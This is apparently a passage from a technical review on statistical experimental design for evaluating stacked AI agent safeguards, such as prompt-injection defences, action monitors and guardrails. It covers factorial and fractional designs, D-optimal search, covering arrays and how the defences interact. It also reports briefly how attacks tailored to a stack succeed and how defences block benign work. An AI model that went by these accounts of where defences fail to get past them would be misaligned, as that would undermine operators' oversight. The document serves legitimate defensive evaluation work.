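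Finding a difference doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that labels based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They recommend restoring the state from the middle of a run, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue.

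In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a failed run, replace one of the agent's actions, and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the original action, then subtract its success rate from the replacement's. Without the placebo, a repair would get credit for runs that would have succeeded on a second try anyway. The same method would work for a safeguard. Experimenters could restore the run just before the file edit, give the agent the clean identifier in half of the continuations and the marked one in the rest, and compare how often it finishes.

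The restored state itself needs checking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states whose recorded contents matched the originals exactly. Of these, 9 continued differently from the live run when the simulated tool-failure rate was 5 per cent, and 20 did when it was 20 per cent. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every difference.

Chen and colleagues' repairs partly meet this standard, because they rerun tasks from the same starting environment with one handoff changed. But they repeated only some comparisons, and the 12 cases supporting their three causes used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Damaged identifiers and over-cleaned short strings plausibly explain the S×C interaction in the Gemini results, but nobody has shown this. Rerunning the relevant cells on Gemini with both problems fixed would show how much of the −13.8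 points disappears.

Traces also help when an experiment finds no interaction. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) stacked four defences for an agent's memory and found that the resulting losses in accuracy did not compound. Two of the four never acted, and a third blocked only three of 750 conversation turns, so the defences had little opportunity to interfere with one another. In *MutMem* (2026), an earlier defence removed every poisoned memory from the agent's selection, so the last defence had nothing to withhold and the experiment could not measure its effect.

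Sometimes a bug in the harness looks like an interaction between safeguards. In Bhowmik's first version of the stack, the nesting of the defences cut one of them off from the memory store, and it failed on every question. The bug was easy to notice because it caused a crash. If it had raised no error, it could have been mistaken for a strong interaction.

### Repairing the stack

In the four-defence stack, Chen and colleagues changed the cleaning step to keep a record of where each piece of text came from. They left the order of the defences and the blocking rules unchanged. Completion of benign tasks rose from 5.0 to 35.0 per cent (from 2 tasks to 14), and completion under attack rose from 7.1 to 34.6 per cent. The fixed attacks never succeeded before or after the repair, although attacks tailored to the original stack sometimes did.

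The repaired stack completes 35 per cent of benign tasks, still less than half the unprotected agent's rate. This is close to the 30 per cent expected from adding up the reductions that the four defences cause separately. The repair may therefore have removed most of the interaction while leaving each defence's own reduction in place, though only a new factorial experiment with the repaired stack could confirm that. Similar repairs to two other stacks produced smaller gains of 7.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

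The drop to 5 per cent also depended heavily on the agent model. Without repair, the same stack completed 47.5 per cent of benign tasks with Qwen-Max and 50.0 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than the repaired stack completed with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The most common visible symptom in the Gemini audit was a malformed tool call, so a model that formats calls more reliably might avoid many of those failures.

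Chen and colleagues turned their findings into 11 rules, such as protecting identifiers from rewriting, and gave them to a coding agent that repaired six new two-defence stacks. The repairs raised benign task completion from 66.7 to 100.0 per cent when the agent had the rules, and to 85.4 per cent when it had only the defences' source code. With eight benign tasks per stack, the two methods differ by only six tasks. One stack completed every benign task before repair, and the repair based on source code alone reduced that to 71.4 per cent.

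## Screening many safeguards with few configurations

A full factorial for ten on-off safeguards needs 2^10 = 1,024 configurations, and most of what it measures is of little use. Of the 1,023 effects it estimates, 10 are main effects, 45 are interactions between two safeguards, and the other 968 are interactions among three or more. A fractional factorial, which the statistician David Finney introduced in 1945, uses only a chosen subset of the configurations. Each estimate then mixes several effects, which is called aliasing, and the experimenter's choice of configurations determines which effects are mixed.

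### Building a fraction

Suppose an operator has five safeguards: an input filter (A), an action monitor (B), a rule that asks the user before every write (C), a network limit (D) and a file limit (E). Testing every combination would take 32 configurations. To use only eight, the experimenter writes out the full factorial for A, B and C, then sets the other two by multiplication, with D = AB and E = AC. These two formulas are called the design's generators.

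| Configuration | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + |

Because D equals AB in every row and any code squared is 1, the product ABD is always +1. So is ACE, and so is the product of the two, A²BCDE = BCDE. Writing I for a column of +1s gives the defining relation:

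I = ABD = ACE = BCDE

Multiplying it by a factor gives that factor's aliases. For the filter,

A = BD = CE = ABCDE

In these eight rows, the column for A is identical to the column for the B×D interaction. The average response with the filter on, minus the average with it off, therefore measures the sum A + BD + CE + ABCDE. If the monitor and the network limit have an interaction of 10 points, the filter's apparent effect is off by 10 points. Running more tasks in the same eight configurations won't correct this error.

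An experimenter can also put a minus sign in a generator, as in D = −AB, to select a different set of eight configurations. The four possible pairs of signs divide the 32 configurations into four such sets, so an operator who already uses one of these configurations can pick the set that includes it.

### Ten safeguards at three resolutions

Each term in the defining relation is called a word. A design's resolution is the length of its shortest word, written in Roman numerals. The example has resolution III because ABD has three letters. Multiplying a three-letter word by one of its letters leaves two letters, so a resolution III design mixes main effects with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, main effects mix only with interactions of three or more factors, but two-way interactions mix with one another. At resolution V, two-way interactions also mix only with interactions of three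 or more factors.

For ten factors, 16 configurations are enough for resolution III. NIST lists ten-factor designs with 32 or 64 configurations at resolution IV and 128 at resolution V. The table uses the earlier figure of 1,500 runs per configuration.

| Design for ten safeguards | Configurations | Runs | Main effects | Two-way interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 1,536,000 | Clear | Clear |
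| Resolution V | 128 | 192,000 | Clear of two- and three-way interactions | All 45 clear of one another |
| Resolution IV | 32 | 48,000 | Clear of two-way interactions | 45 share at most 21 estimates |
| Resolution III | 16 | 24,000 | Each mixed with at least two two-way interactions | Not separable |
| Plackett–Burman | 12 | 18,000 | Each partly mixed with 36 two-way interactions | Not separable |

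The last row is a design Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published in 1946. It handles up to N − 1 factors in N configurations, where N is a multiple of four. Chang and Li (2026) print the 12-configuration version in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*. Its first row is + + − + + + − − − + −, each of the next ten rows shifts the previous one a place to the right, and the last row is all minus. An experimenter with ten safeguards leaves out one column.

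Here the aliasing is partial. Each main-effect estimate includes plus or minus one third of every two-way interaction that doesn't involve that safeguard. A single interaction of 12 points would therefore shift the estimates for the other eight safeguards by 4 points each, some up and some down. In the 16-configuration design, the same interaction would shift either one main-effect estimate by the full 12 points or none at all. Neither design is obviously preferable, because small errors in many estimates are harder to notice, but one large error can lead the operator to remove the wrong safeguard.

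All the designs in the table turn each safeguard on in half of the configurations, so the average configuration has five of the ten on. In *DefenseComposer*, agents with only four defences completed 29 per cent of benign tasks on average, so a screen of ten safeguards may run into a floor effect. *TCARD* (2026) constructs designs that limit how many components are on at once. Its example screens 15 optional prompt instructions in 21 configurations, each with three instructions active. This approach would suit an operator who never plans to run more than three or four safeguards together, though it provides little information about larger stacks.

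### Fewer configurations or fewer runs

Using fewer configurations does not by itself make the estimates more precise. The precision of a main effect depends on the total number of runs, as the earlier formula 4σ²/N shows. Xinyuan Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, shows that even when effects vary between experimental units, running only a fraction of the configurations gives no gain in estimated precision on average if the total number of runs is fixed.

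Software can often switch an AI agent's safeguards in seconds, so an operator with 24,000 runs could divide them among 16 configurations with 1,500 runs each, or among all 1,024 with about 23 each. Both plans would estimate main effects with about the same precision, and the second has no aliasing. However, 23 runs can't cover every task, which makes it difficult to pair configurations by task.

One solution is to give different tasks different fractions. Changing the signs of the generators divides the 1,024 configurations into 64 fractions of 16. The earlier example had 5 models and 100 tasks, and each of the 500 model–task pairs can be randomly assigned one of these fractions. Every comparison is then between runs of the same model on the same task. Xinyuan Chen proves that drawing a fraction at random in this way gives an unbiased estimate, so the aliased interactions add noise that averages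 out over many tasks.

A fixed fraction still makes sense if each configuration takes a lot of work to set up. Someone may have to train reviewers for it, check that its safeguards work together, or read its traces by hand. A fixed fraction also suits an operator who wants a reliable rate for each configuration tested, since 23 runs are far too few to estimate one.

### Half of the control-room grid

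The control-room grid of Lee and colleagues is a good test of a resolution III design because the full answer is known. Its factors are the scenario (S), the guardrails (G) and the safety advisor (A). Suppose the experimenters had run only the four cells where SGA = +1:

| Scenario | Guardrails | Advisor | Unsafe sessions of 72 | Unsafe-outcome rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Off | Present | 13 | 18.1% |
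| Steady | On | Absent | 15 | 20.8% |
| Leak | Off | Absent | 17 | 23.6% |
| Leak | On | Present | 21 | 29.2% |

The unsafe-outcome rate is (15 + 21)/144 = 25.0 per cent with the guardrails on and (13 + 17)/144 = 20.8 per cent with them off. The guardrails appear to raise it by 4.2 points, whereas in the full grid they lower it by 6.9. The results differ because the defining relation I = SGA makes G an alias of S×A, which is +11.1 points in the full grid, so the estimate is the sum of the two effects, −6.9 + 11.1 = +4.2. An estimate from the other four cells, where SGA = −1, subtracts the interaction instead.

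| Effect | Cells with SGA = +1 | Cells with SGA = −1 | Full grid | Alias and its size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | +4.2 | −18.1 | −6.9 | S×A, +11.1 |
| A | +1.4 | −6.9 | −2.8 | S×G, +4.2 |
| S | +6.9 | +20.8 | +13.9 | G×A, −6.9 |

With 288 sessions, each half-grid estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the +4.2 is too small to show that the guardrails do harm. Running more sessions in these cells would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on the wrong value.

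The chosen half also leaves out the best cell, where the plant was steady, both protections were present and the rate was 1.4 per cent. Adding up the main effects estimated from the four chosen cells gives a predicted rate of 22.2 per cent for that cell.

The grid of Lee and colleagues also includes Claude Haiku 4.5, and for this model the same four cells mislead in the opposite direction. They put the guardrails' effect at −3.8 points, while all eight cells give +2.1. An experimenter comparing the two models on the half fraction would conclude that the guardrails hurt GPT-5.4-mini and help Claude Haiku 4.5, the reverse of what the full grid suggests. (None of these estimates is much more than two standard errors from zero, so even the full grid doesn't settle the directions.)

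Resolution IV does better on the one set of safeguards for which we can check it. The four-defence stack from *DefenseComposer* has results for all 16 combinations. Setting the product of the four codes to +1 selects the eight combinations with an even number of defences, and setting it to −1 selects the other eight. The effects on benign completion, in percentage points, are:

| Defence | All 16 | Even half | Odd half |
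| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | −18.1 | −26.9 | −9.4 |
| PromptArmor | −3.8 | −6.9 | −0.6 |
| TaskShield | −19.4 | −9.4 | −29.4 |
| CommandSans | −28.1 | −31.9 | −24.4 |

Both halves give all the correct signs and correctly show PromptArmor as having the smallest penalty. They give different answers about which of the other defences is worst, because this stack has three-way interactions of up to 10 points. Either half would therefore be enough to decide which defences need a closer look, but not to rank them.

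### A half fraction on language models

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to test five published changes to small language models. The changes were extra normalisation (S), an attention gate that scales the output of the attention layers (G), mixture-of-experts layers (E), the Muon optimiser (M) and a hybrid that replaced most attention layers (H). The defining relation I = GMSEH selected 16 of the 32 configurations. Sengupta trained each one twice with different random seeds and measured the loss, or prediction error, on held-out text.

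The four helpful changes had main effects of −0.098 (E), −0.051 (M), −0.037 (H) and −0.019 (S). The gate's main effect was +0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The largest two-way interaction was +0.012, about an eighth of the largest main effect, so a builder who assumed that the gains add up would make only modest errors. The interactions were small but real, since they had a correlation of 0.94 between the two seeds.

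The gate had looked useful when Sengupta added it alone to the unmodified model, cutting the loss by 0.019. That comparison required an extra configuration because the unmodified model was not among the 16. The 16 also did not include the model with every change except the gate, so the experiment does not directly test whether to remove the gate from the best configuration.

With one run per configuration, the 16 results are only enough to estimate the average and 15 effects, which leaves nothing to measure noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their typical size as noise. It put the variation between runs at about 0.020, roughly six times the 0.0036 that the repeated runs showed. Only three effects stood out against Lenth's estimate, while four of five main effects and six of ten two-way interactions stood out against the estimate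 from repeated runs. Safety experiments normally run each configuration many times, so the experimenter can estimate noise from those runs without Lenth's assumption.

Repetition did not remove the aliasing, so the +0.012 could come from the interaction between Muon and the hybrid or from the three-way interaction of the other changes. Sengupta also points out that two large effects with opposite signs could produce a small estimate.

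### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

Statisticians justify these designs with three assumptions. Effect sparsity means that only a few effects matter. Hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way ones. Heredity means that an interaction is more likely to matter if the main effects of its factors do.

The best-known evidence for them comes from 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, which Li, Sudarsanam and Frey surveyed in 2006 and Li also analyses in *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*. In the 2006 survey, about 41 per cent of main effects and 11 per cent of two-way interactions were active, meaning distinguishable from noise. Active three-way interactions were rarer still. A two-way interaction was active about a third of the time when both of its factors had active main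 effects, about one time in twenty when only one did, and almost never when neither did.

These figures support hierarchy and heredity better than sparsity. If ten safeguards followed these figures, about four main effects and five interactions would be active. Only a small percentage of interactions would be active, but ten safeguards form 45 pairs that could interact. The share of active factors can also be much higher. In one application that Chang and Li describe, seven of ten biosensor factors were significant in a 12-configuration screen.

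It is difficult to say whether safeguards fit the pattern, since few full factorials exist and larger experiments detect smaller effects. Comparing the sizes of effects within each experiment avoids the second problem:

| Experiment | Largest main effect | Largest interaction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five model changes (Sengupta), loss | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| Four-defence stack, benign completion | 28.1 points | 13.8 points | 0.49 |
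| Control room, unsafe-outcome rate | 13.9 points | 11.1 points | 0.80 |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter, completion under attack | 7.9 points | 18.8 points | 2.4 |

In the three experiments on safeguards, interactions are much larger relative to main effects than in the experiment on model training. This comparison exaggerates the difference because researchers highlighted the last pair and the four-defence stack for their unusual results. The last pair's interaction also depends on a doubtful measurement of Delimiters used by itself. Still, there is good reason to expect large interactions between safeguards that act on the same text and tool calls and often catch the same harm.

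Relying on heredity also looks risky. Under strict heredity, an experimenter would drop the control-room advisor after the screen because its main effect is near zero, and would miss S×A, the largest interaction in the grid.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested all 32 subsets of five components of an agent's harness, such as tool use and planning, on two benchmarks. Main effects alone explained 91.6 per cent of the variance, and this simple model scored better than one with all the two-way interactions on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. However, one component, tool use, accounted for 70 per cent of the harness's value. An effect that large can make main effects account for most of the variance even when smaller components interact. Some components did harm alone but helped in particular combinations.

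Resolution III designs such as I = SGA therefore seem a poor default for safeguards. A resolution IV design avoids confounding main effects with the two-way interactions that the evidence gives most reason to expect, and for ten safeguards it needs only 16 more configurations.

### Fold-over and staged follow-up

An experimenter who has already run a resolution III design can repair it by adding its mirror image, with every safeguard that was on now off and the reverse. In the mirror image the codes for A, B and D all change sign, but the product BD does not. For the five safeguards, leaving out the five-way interaction, the filter's estimates from the two halves are:

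original half: A + BD + CE

mirror half: A − BD − CE

The average of the two estimates is A, and half their difference is BD + CE. The 16 configurations together have the defining relation I = BCDE, so the combined design is resolution IV. For ten safeguards, a 16-configuration screen and its mirror image form a 32-configuration design that is also resolution IV.

NIST's *Process Improvement*, a chapter of its engineering handbook, also lists alternative fold-overs. For example, reversing only the monitor's setting in the second half separates its main effect and all its two-way interactions from the rest. If the monitor is the only safeguard in question, this requires less testing than estimating every effect, but it leaves the filter's effect mixed with CE.

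The SGA = −1 cells are the fold-over of the control-room half. Averaging +4.2 and −18.1 gives the guardrails' −6.9, and half their difference gives the S×A interaction of 11.1. If the provider updated the model between the two halves and every rate rose equally, neither figure would change, because both come from comparisons within a half. But if the update changed how well the guardrails work, that change could not be distinguished from an S×A interaction. Xinyuan Chen's proofs for planned fold-overs also assume that outcomes don't depend on the stage.

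Experimenters can also use the first stage to decide what to study next. Chang and Li describe a drug study that screened eight factors in 12 configurations, then ran a full factorial on three of them, for a total of 20 configurations instead of 256. In the even half of the four-defence stack, the largest two-way estimate is −20.6 points, which mixes Spotlighting×CommandSans with PromptArmor×TaskShield. The heredity principle suggests that the first pair is responsible, since those two defences have the largest main effects. This guess is mostly right, as the full factorial gives −13.8 points for the first pair and −6.9 for the second. A follow-up with all combinations of Spotlighting and CommandSans, and the other two defences held fixed, would have tested it.

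*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) shows why follow-up should repeat a screen's apparent findings. Chavarro Polania screened five language-model training settings in 16 configurations, with a single two-minute run of each, and all five settings seemed to matter. When the whole screen was repeated with five seeds at five and ten minutes, one setting no longer had a detectable effect. Longer training may have contributed, since every effect shrank with it.

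The same study compared the screen's best result at ten minutes with the best result from each of five sets of 16 random configurations. Three sets matched or beat the screen, so random search was as good at finding one strong configuration in a space of 32. The best configuration in each of the five sets had the smaller depth and the smaller batch size, but the experimenter would need the screen to know that these settings were the reason it did well.

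The best configuration also changed with training time. At 60 minutes, a configuration with a middle width setting, which the two-level screen had not included, beat the screen's winner. An operator who screens safeguards on short tasks could be similarly misled about long ones.

A safeguard that has no effect in the screen may still help on other tasks. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) added four optional components to a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. With one simulator, the most useful component was a check that stopped the agent from finishing with files missing. With another, the files were usually complete and the gains came from stored notes and document search. Someone who screened only on the second simulator might have dropped the check. It is safer to drop a safeguard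 only after screening on the kinds of task the agent will face and checking that the scaffold does as well without it.

### Designs for dozens of factors

Definitive screening designs, which Bradley Jones and Christopher Nachtsheim introduced in 2011, suit settings that have a middle value, such as monitor thresholds. The basic design for k factors has 2k + 1 configurations, so ten thresholds need 21. It consists of mirror-image pairs, each with one threshold at its middle level and the rest at their extremes, plus one configuration with every threshold at its middle level. The mirror images keep main effects from being confounded with two-way interactions, and the middle levels can reveal curvature, for instance if a moderate threshold works better than either extreme. Two-way interactions are still partly confounded with one another. On-off safeguards have no middle level, so they need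 a modified version of the design.

A supersaturated design has fewer configurations than the statistical model has coefficients. It could be useful for a monitor made of many rules, such as the 174 that Yang tested, where even a Plackett–Burman design would need 176 configurations. The experimenter can't estimate every main effect and has to assume that only a few matter in order to find them.

In *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026) screen factors in rounds. After each round they fit a regression that shrinks small effects to zero, drop the weakest factors and fix the strongest at their better level. In one simulated example with 80 factors, of which five mattered, the first round used 40 configurations and eliminated 64 factors. Two more rounds used 7 and 2 configurations, and the procedure found all five factors using 49 configurations in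 total. A single-round analysis with the same kind of regression typically kept about 19 factors.

That example had only main effects. When interactions dominated the response, the default regression failed and Han and colleagues had to score the factors another way. Fixing the strongest factors early also means later rounds test the other factors with the strongest ones at a single setting. For safeguards, this could hide an effect like the advisor's, which depends on whether the guardrails are on.

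Sequential bifurcation needs even fewer configurations if its assumptions hold. Bert Bettonvil and Jack Kleijnen developed it for simulations with very many inputs. The experimenter first compares all factors off with all factors on. If the response changes, the next configuration turns on only half of the factors, which shows how much of the change comes from each half. The experimenter discards any group with no effect and keeps splitting the others. If one factor out of 64 matters and there is no noise, the search takes eight configurations, two for the first comparison and six for the splits.

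The method assumes that the experimenter knows the direction of every effect, so that effects within a group can't cancel. If a group contains one safeguard that lowers the unsafe-outcome rate by 10 points and another that raises it by 10, the group appears to do nothing, and the experimenter discards both. Pairing each configuration with its mirror image, as in a fold-over, keeps two-way interactions from biasing the estimates of the main effects, but it doesn't prevent this cancellation.

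Operators can't assume they know these directions. The control-room advisor may do harm during a leak, and PromptArmor raises benign completion by 32.5 points in one combination and lowers it by 27.5 in another. Even the effect on delay can be positive or negative, since the four-defence stack finished its runs sooner than the unprotected agent.

The direction of each rule's effect is known when the experimenter replays a fixed set of recorded actions through a monitor that blocks any action flagged by at least one rule. Adding a rule then never reduces the number of harmful actions caught or harmless actions blocked. But the experimenter can also log each rule's result separately in one pass over the recording, so no search is needed.

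## Designs for settings with several levels and forbidden combinations

The six-factor scaffold has factors with two, three or four levels, and only 612 of its 864 combinations are distinct and able to run. Two-level fractions don't fit it, because they assume that every safeguard is either on or off and that every combination can run. Standard tables of designs don't cover a case like this, so the experimenter has to build a design by computer.

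The usual method is D-optimal design. The experimenter writes down a statistical model, lists the configurations that can run, and decides how many to test. A program then searches the list for the set that will give the most precise estimates of the model's coefficients.

### Counting the coefficients

An experiment needs at least as many distinct configurations as the model has coefficients. A factor with l levels has l − 1 main-effect coefficients, and a pair of factors has one interaction coefficient for each product of their main-effect terms. With all two-way interactions, the total is

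1 + Σ(lᵢ − 1) + Σ(lᵢ − 1)(lⱼ − 1)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of factors. For the scaffold's six factors, this gives 1 + 13 + 69 = 83. Four of these drop out: two because "no monitor" has no threshold, one because "never defer" has no reviewer team, and one because "defer flagged actions" can't run without a monitor.

That leaves 79 coefficients, compared with 14 for main effects alone. At 1,500 runs per configuration, testing 79 configurations takes 118,500 runs, while testing all 612 takes 918,000.

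### How the search works

The program writes the design as a matrix X, with a row for each planned configuration and a column for each coefficient. If the results are independent and each has variance σ², the covariance matrix of the estimates is σ²(X′X)⁻¹. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of X′X, because a larger determinant means a smaller joint margin of error for all the coefficients. If the determinant is zero, the data can't separate some of the coefficients.

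Take a monitor and a rule that defers whatever the monitor flags. The rule can't work without the monitor, so only three configurations are possible: neither, the monitor alone, and both. Suppose the experimenter has six equal batches of runs and wants the mean and two main effects. If the three configurations get n₁, n₂ and n₃ batches, the determinant is 16n₁n₂n₃. The program starts from a random allocation and makes the swap that raises the determinant most:

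| Step | Neither | Monitor alone | Both | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start | 4 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| After one swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96 |
| After two swaps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 128 |

No further swap improves the design, so the search stops. Adding the interaction would give the model four coefficients, but only three configurations are possible, so the determinant would be zero no matter how many runs the experimenter did.

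This procedure goes back to Valerii Fedorov's work in 1972. A later version, coordinate exchange, changes one setting of a row at a time instead of replacing the whole row. *Optimal Design of Experiments for Nonlinear Response Surface Models* (2018) notes that this saves computing time when there are many runs and factors. But changing one setting can produce a forbidden configuration, such as one with the monitor off and the deferral rule on. With only 612 candidates, replacing whole rows with others from the allowed list is simpler.

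Both methods can get stuck at a design that no single swap improves. Programs therefore repeat the search from many random starts and keep the best result. *D- and A-optimal Screening Designs* (2022) points out that this result still may not be the best possible design.

### What the result depends on

A D-optimal design is optimal only for the model the experimenter specified. If the model assumes that a monitor's threshold has a linear effect, the search will favour the lowest and highest thresholds. The experimenter could then miss a moderate threshold that works better than either.

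According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, the best set of n configurations can be very different from the best set of n − 1. An experimenter who has to cut the budget should therefore run the search again rather than just delete rows from the existing design.

Yes-or-no responses create another difficulty, because the search favours configurations that fail often. In a logistic regression, each configuration's weight in the determinant is p(1 − p), where p is its unsafe-outcome rate. A configuration with a 50 per cent rate has about 13 times the weight of one with a 2 per cent rate, and the experimenter has to guess these rates in advance. The algorithm in *Bayesian D-Optimal Design of Experiments with Quantitative and Qualitative Responses* (2023) starts by discarding candidates with predicted probabilities outside the range 0.15 to 0.85. For a safety scaffold,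 that would remove most configurations anyone would want to deploy, so the experimenter should add some of them back by hand.

### A design that lost 75 configurations

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) uses a D-optimal design to test systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from what they find. Like safety scaffolds, these systems have many interacting components with several settings each, though the paper's test framework, LASAGNA, doesn't test safeguards.

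| Factor | Levels | Main-effect coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding model | 4 | 3 |
| Splitting of documents | 4 | 3 |
| Enrichment of the index | 4 | 3 |
| Retrieval method | 3 | 2 |
| Rewriting of the query | 5 | 4 |
| Reranking of results | 4 | 3 |
| Compression of the text | 2 | 1 |
| Checks on the answer | 4 | 3 |

The levels of the eight factors multiply to 30,720 configurations, which would have cost about $600,000 in model calls alone. Each factor needs one fewer main-effect coefficient than it has levels, for a total of 22. For each of the 28 pairs of factors, the number of interaction coefficients is the product of the two factors' main-effect counts. These products sum to (22² − 66)/2 = 209, where 66 is the sum of the squares of the eight counts. With the mean, the model has 1 + 22 + 209 = 232 coefficients. Levy and colleagues planned 242 configurations, ten more than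 the minimum needed to estimate them.

They ran 167 configurations. They dropped 63 that used GraphRAG, one of the four kinds of enrichment, and another 12 failed. Without GraphRAG, the model has fewer coefficients, 1 + 21 + 190 = 212, but still more than the number of configurations run. Faithfulness scores, which measure whether the retrieved text supports the answer, cover even fewer configurations and only three of the four embedding models.

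| Configurations | Number | Coefficients in the joint model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned | 242 | 232 |
| If only the 12 failures had occurred | 230 | 232 |
| If only GraphRAG had gone | 179 | 212 |
| Run | 167 | 212 |
| Scored for faithfulness | 122 | 193 |

Either loss alone would have made it impossible to estimate all the interactions jointly. With fewer configurations than coefficients, the determinant is zero, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The plan had only ten spare configurations, and 12 failed. Testing each configuration on more queries wouldn't help.

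Levy and colleagues dropped GraphRAG because it doubled the response time without improving retrieval when they tested it by itself in four configurations. This reason is also a little awkward, since they argue in the same study that isolated tests of this kind are unreliable, and this one didn't measure faithfulness.

### Conflicting statements about what can be estimated

In their appendix, Levy and colleagues write that all 22 main effects and 28 two-way interactions can be estimated from the 167 configurations. They say something similar about the 122 configurations with faithfulness scores. But in the main text they write that a design of this size can't support all 28 interactions, and an audit elsewhere in the appendix lists the joint faithfulness model as impossible to fit.

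The statements about interactions are compatible if "estimable" means one pair at a time. A model with the mean, the 21 remaining main-effect coefficients and the largest single interaction has 1 + 21 + 12 = 34 coefficients, which 167 configurations can support. However, because of aliasing, each estimate can absorb part of the effects of the 27 interactions left out of the model. The count of 22 main effects is wrong whether the interactions are estimated one pair at a time or together, since one of the 22 belonged to GraphRAG.

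Levy and colleagues also tried to rescue the joint test by analysing 4,820 individual answers. These came from only 113 configurations, because the records for nine were missing. The model had 92 independent interaction terms and 21 terms for the mean and main effects. That is 113 terms, as many as there are configurations, so the model gives each configuration its own average. The estimated two-way interaction therefore includes everything the main effects leave unexplained, including higher-order interactions and some noise.

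Interactions accounted for 4.0 per cent of the variation left over by the main effects when calculated from individual answers, and 42.8 per cent when calculated from averages. Levy and colleagues had said in advance that they would look for at least 20 per cent. They withdrew the lower figure, kept the higher one only as a sensitivity check, and reported that the test was not met. That is a fair way to report it, but neither figure is really an answer to the original question.

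Their follow-up was much more informative. In the broad analysis, one interaction had stood out for faithfulness, between query rewriting and answer checks, with a share of about 20 per cent. They then ran all 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of those two factors and held the others fixed. The interaction was still detectable (p = 0.007), but its share was only 3.3 per cent. The first estimate was likely too high because it was chosen as the largest of 28, and it may also have included the effects of other interactions. An experimenter with a depleted design for safeguards can follow up pairs that appear to interact in the same way.

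### Predicted and observed gains

LASAGNA's best-known result doesn't depend on the joint model. Levy and colleagues measured retrieval with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The baseline scored 0.412. Three changes, each tested alone, gave these gains:

| Change | Gain alone | Loss when removed from the full pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
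| Add a reranking model | 0.084 | 0.072 |
| Add a short document prefix to passages | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| Switch off a step that favours varied results | 0.046 | 0.029 |
| Sum | 0.192 | 0.156 |

The three changes, measured separately, gave gains totalling 0.192 on a baseline score of 0.412. If these gains simply added up, the score would improve by 46.6 per cent. The full pipeline with all three changes scored 0.483, an improvement of 17.2 per cent. Across 17 combinations of techniques, the actual gain fell short of the predicted gain by 7 to 72 per cent, with a median of 41 per cent.

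Removing any one technique from the full pipeline lowers the score by nearly as much as that technique raises it separately. Levy and colleagues suggest that the techniques partly overlap in their effects, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the shortfall, because each removal would then make little difference. Some of the other differences between the full pipeline and the baseline probably lower the pipeline's score. A full factorial of the three techniques on the baseline would need eight configurations and would show how much of the shortfall comes from the techniques themselves.

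### Covering arrays

An experimenter who only wants to know whether any combination of safeguards breaks something can use a covering array. An array of strength t is a set of configurations in which, for any t factors, every combination of their settings appears at least once. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, contrast this with an orthogonal array, in which each combination must appear equally often. Dropping that requirement makes covering arrays very small.

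For pairs of on-off switches, the minimum size is known. N configurations can cover at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) switches, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Six configurations are therefore enough for C(5, 3) = 10 safeguards, as Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*. Here is one such array for safeguards A to J:

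| Configuration | Safeguards switched on |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Each safeguard is on in configuration 1 and in two of the other five configurations, and no two safeguards share the same two. Any two safeguards are therefore both on in configuration 1, and each is on without the other in at least one of the other five. At least one of the two is on in at most four of those five, so both are off in at least one.

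Suppose J defers whatever monitor A flags, so J can't run without A. Configurations 5 and 6 break this rule. We can fix them by switching J off in both and adding a seventh configuration with only A and J on. The seven configurations then cover every pair of settings that can occur. Switching A on in both would also fix them, but would leave no configuration with both A and B off.

Repairing an array by hand gets harder as rules are added. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method is fast in every case. Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025), in *How Low Can We Go?*, tested a search program on 47 configurable software systems and proved that its array was the smallest possible for 63 per cent of them. Their proofs use sets of combinations in which no two can occur in the same configuration, so each combination needs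 its own. The six-factor scaffold has 15 possible pairings of monitor and deferral rule, so covering all pairs takes at least 15 configurations, compared with the 79 needed to estimate all two-way interactions.

A covering array needs so few configurations because it doesn't estimate effects. Six configurations are too few to separate even ten main effects. If configuration 1 fails, any of its 45 pairs of safeguards, or a larger group, could be responsible, and the experimenter needs further tests to find out which.

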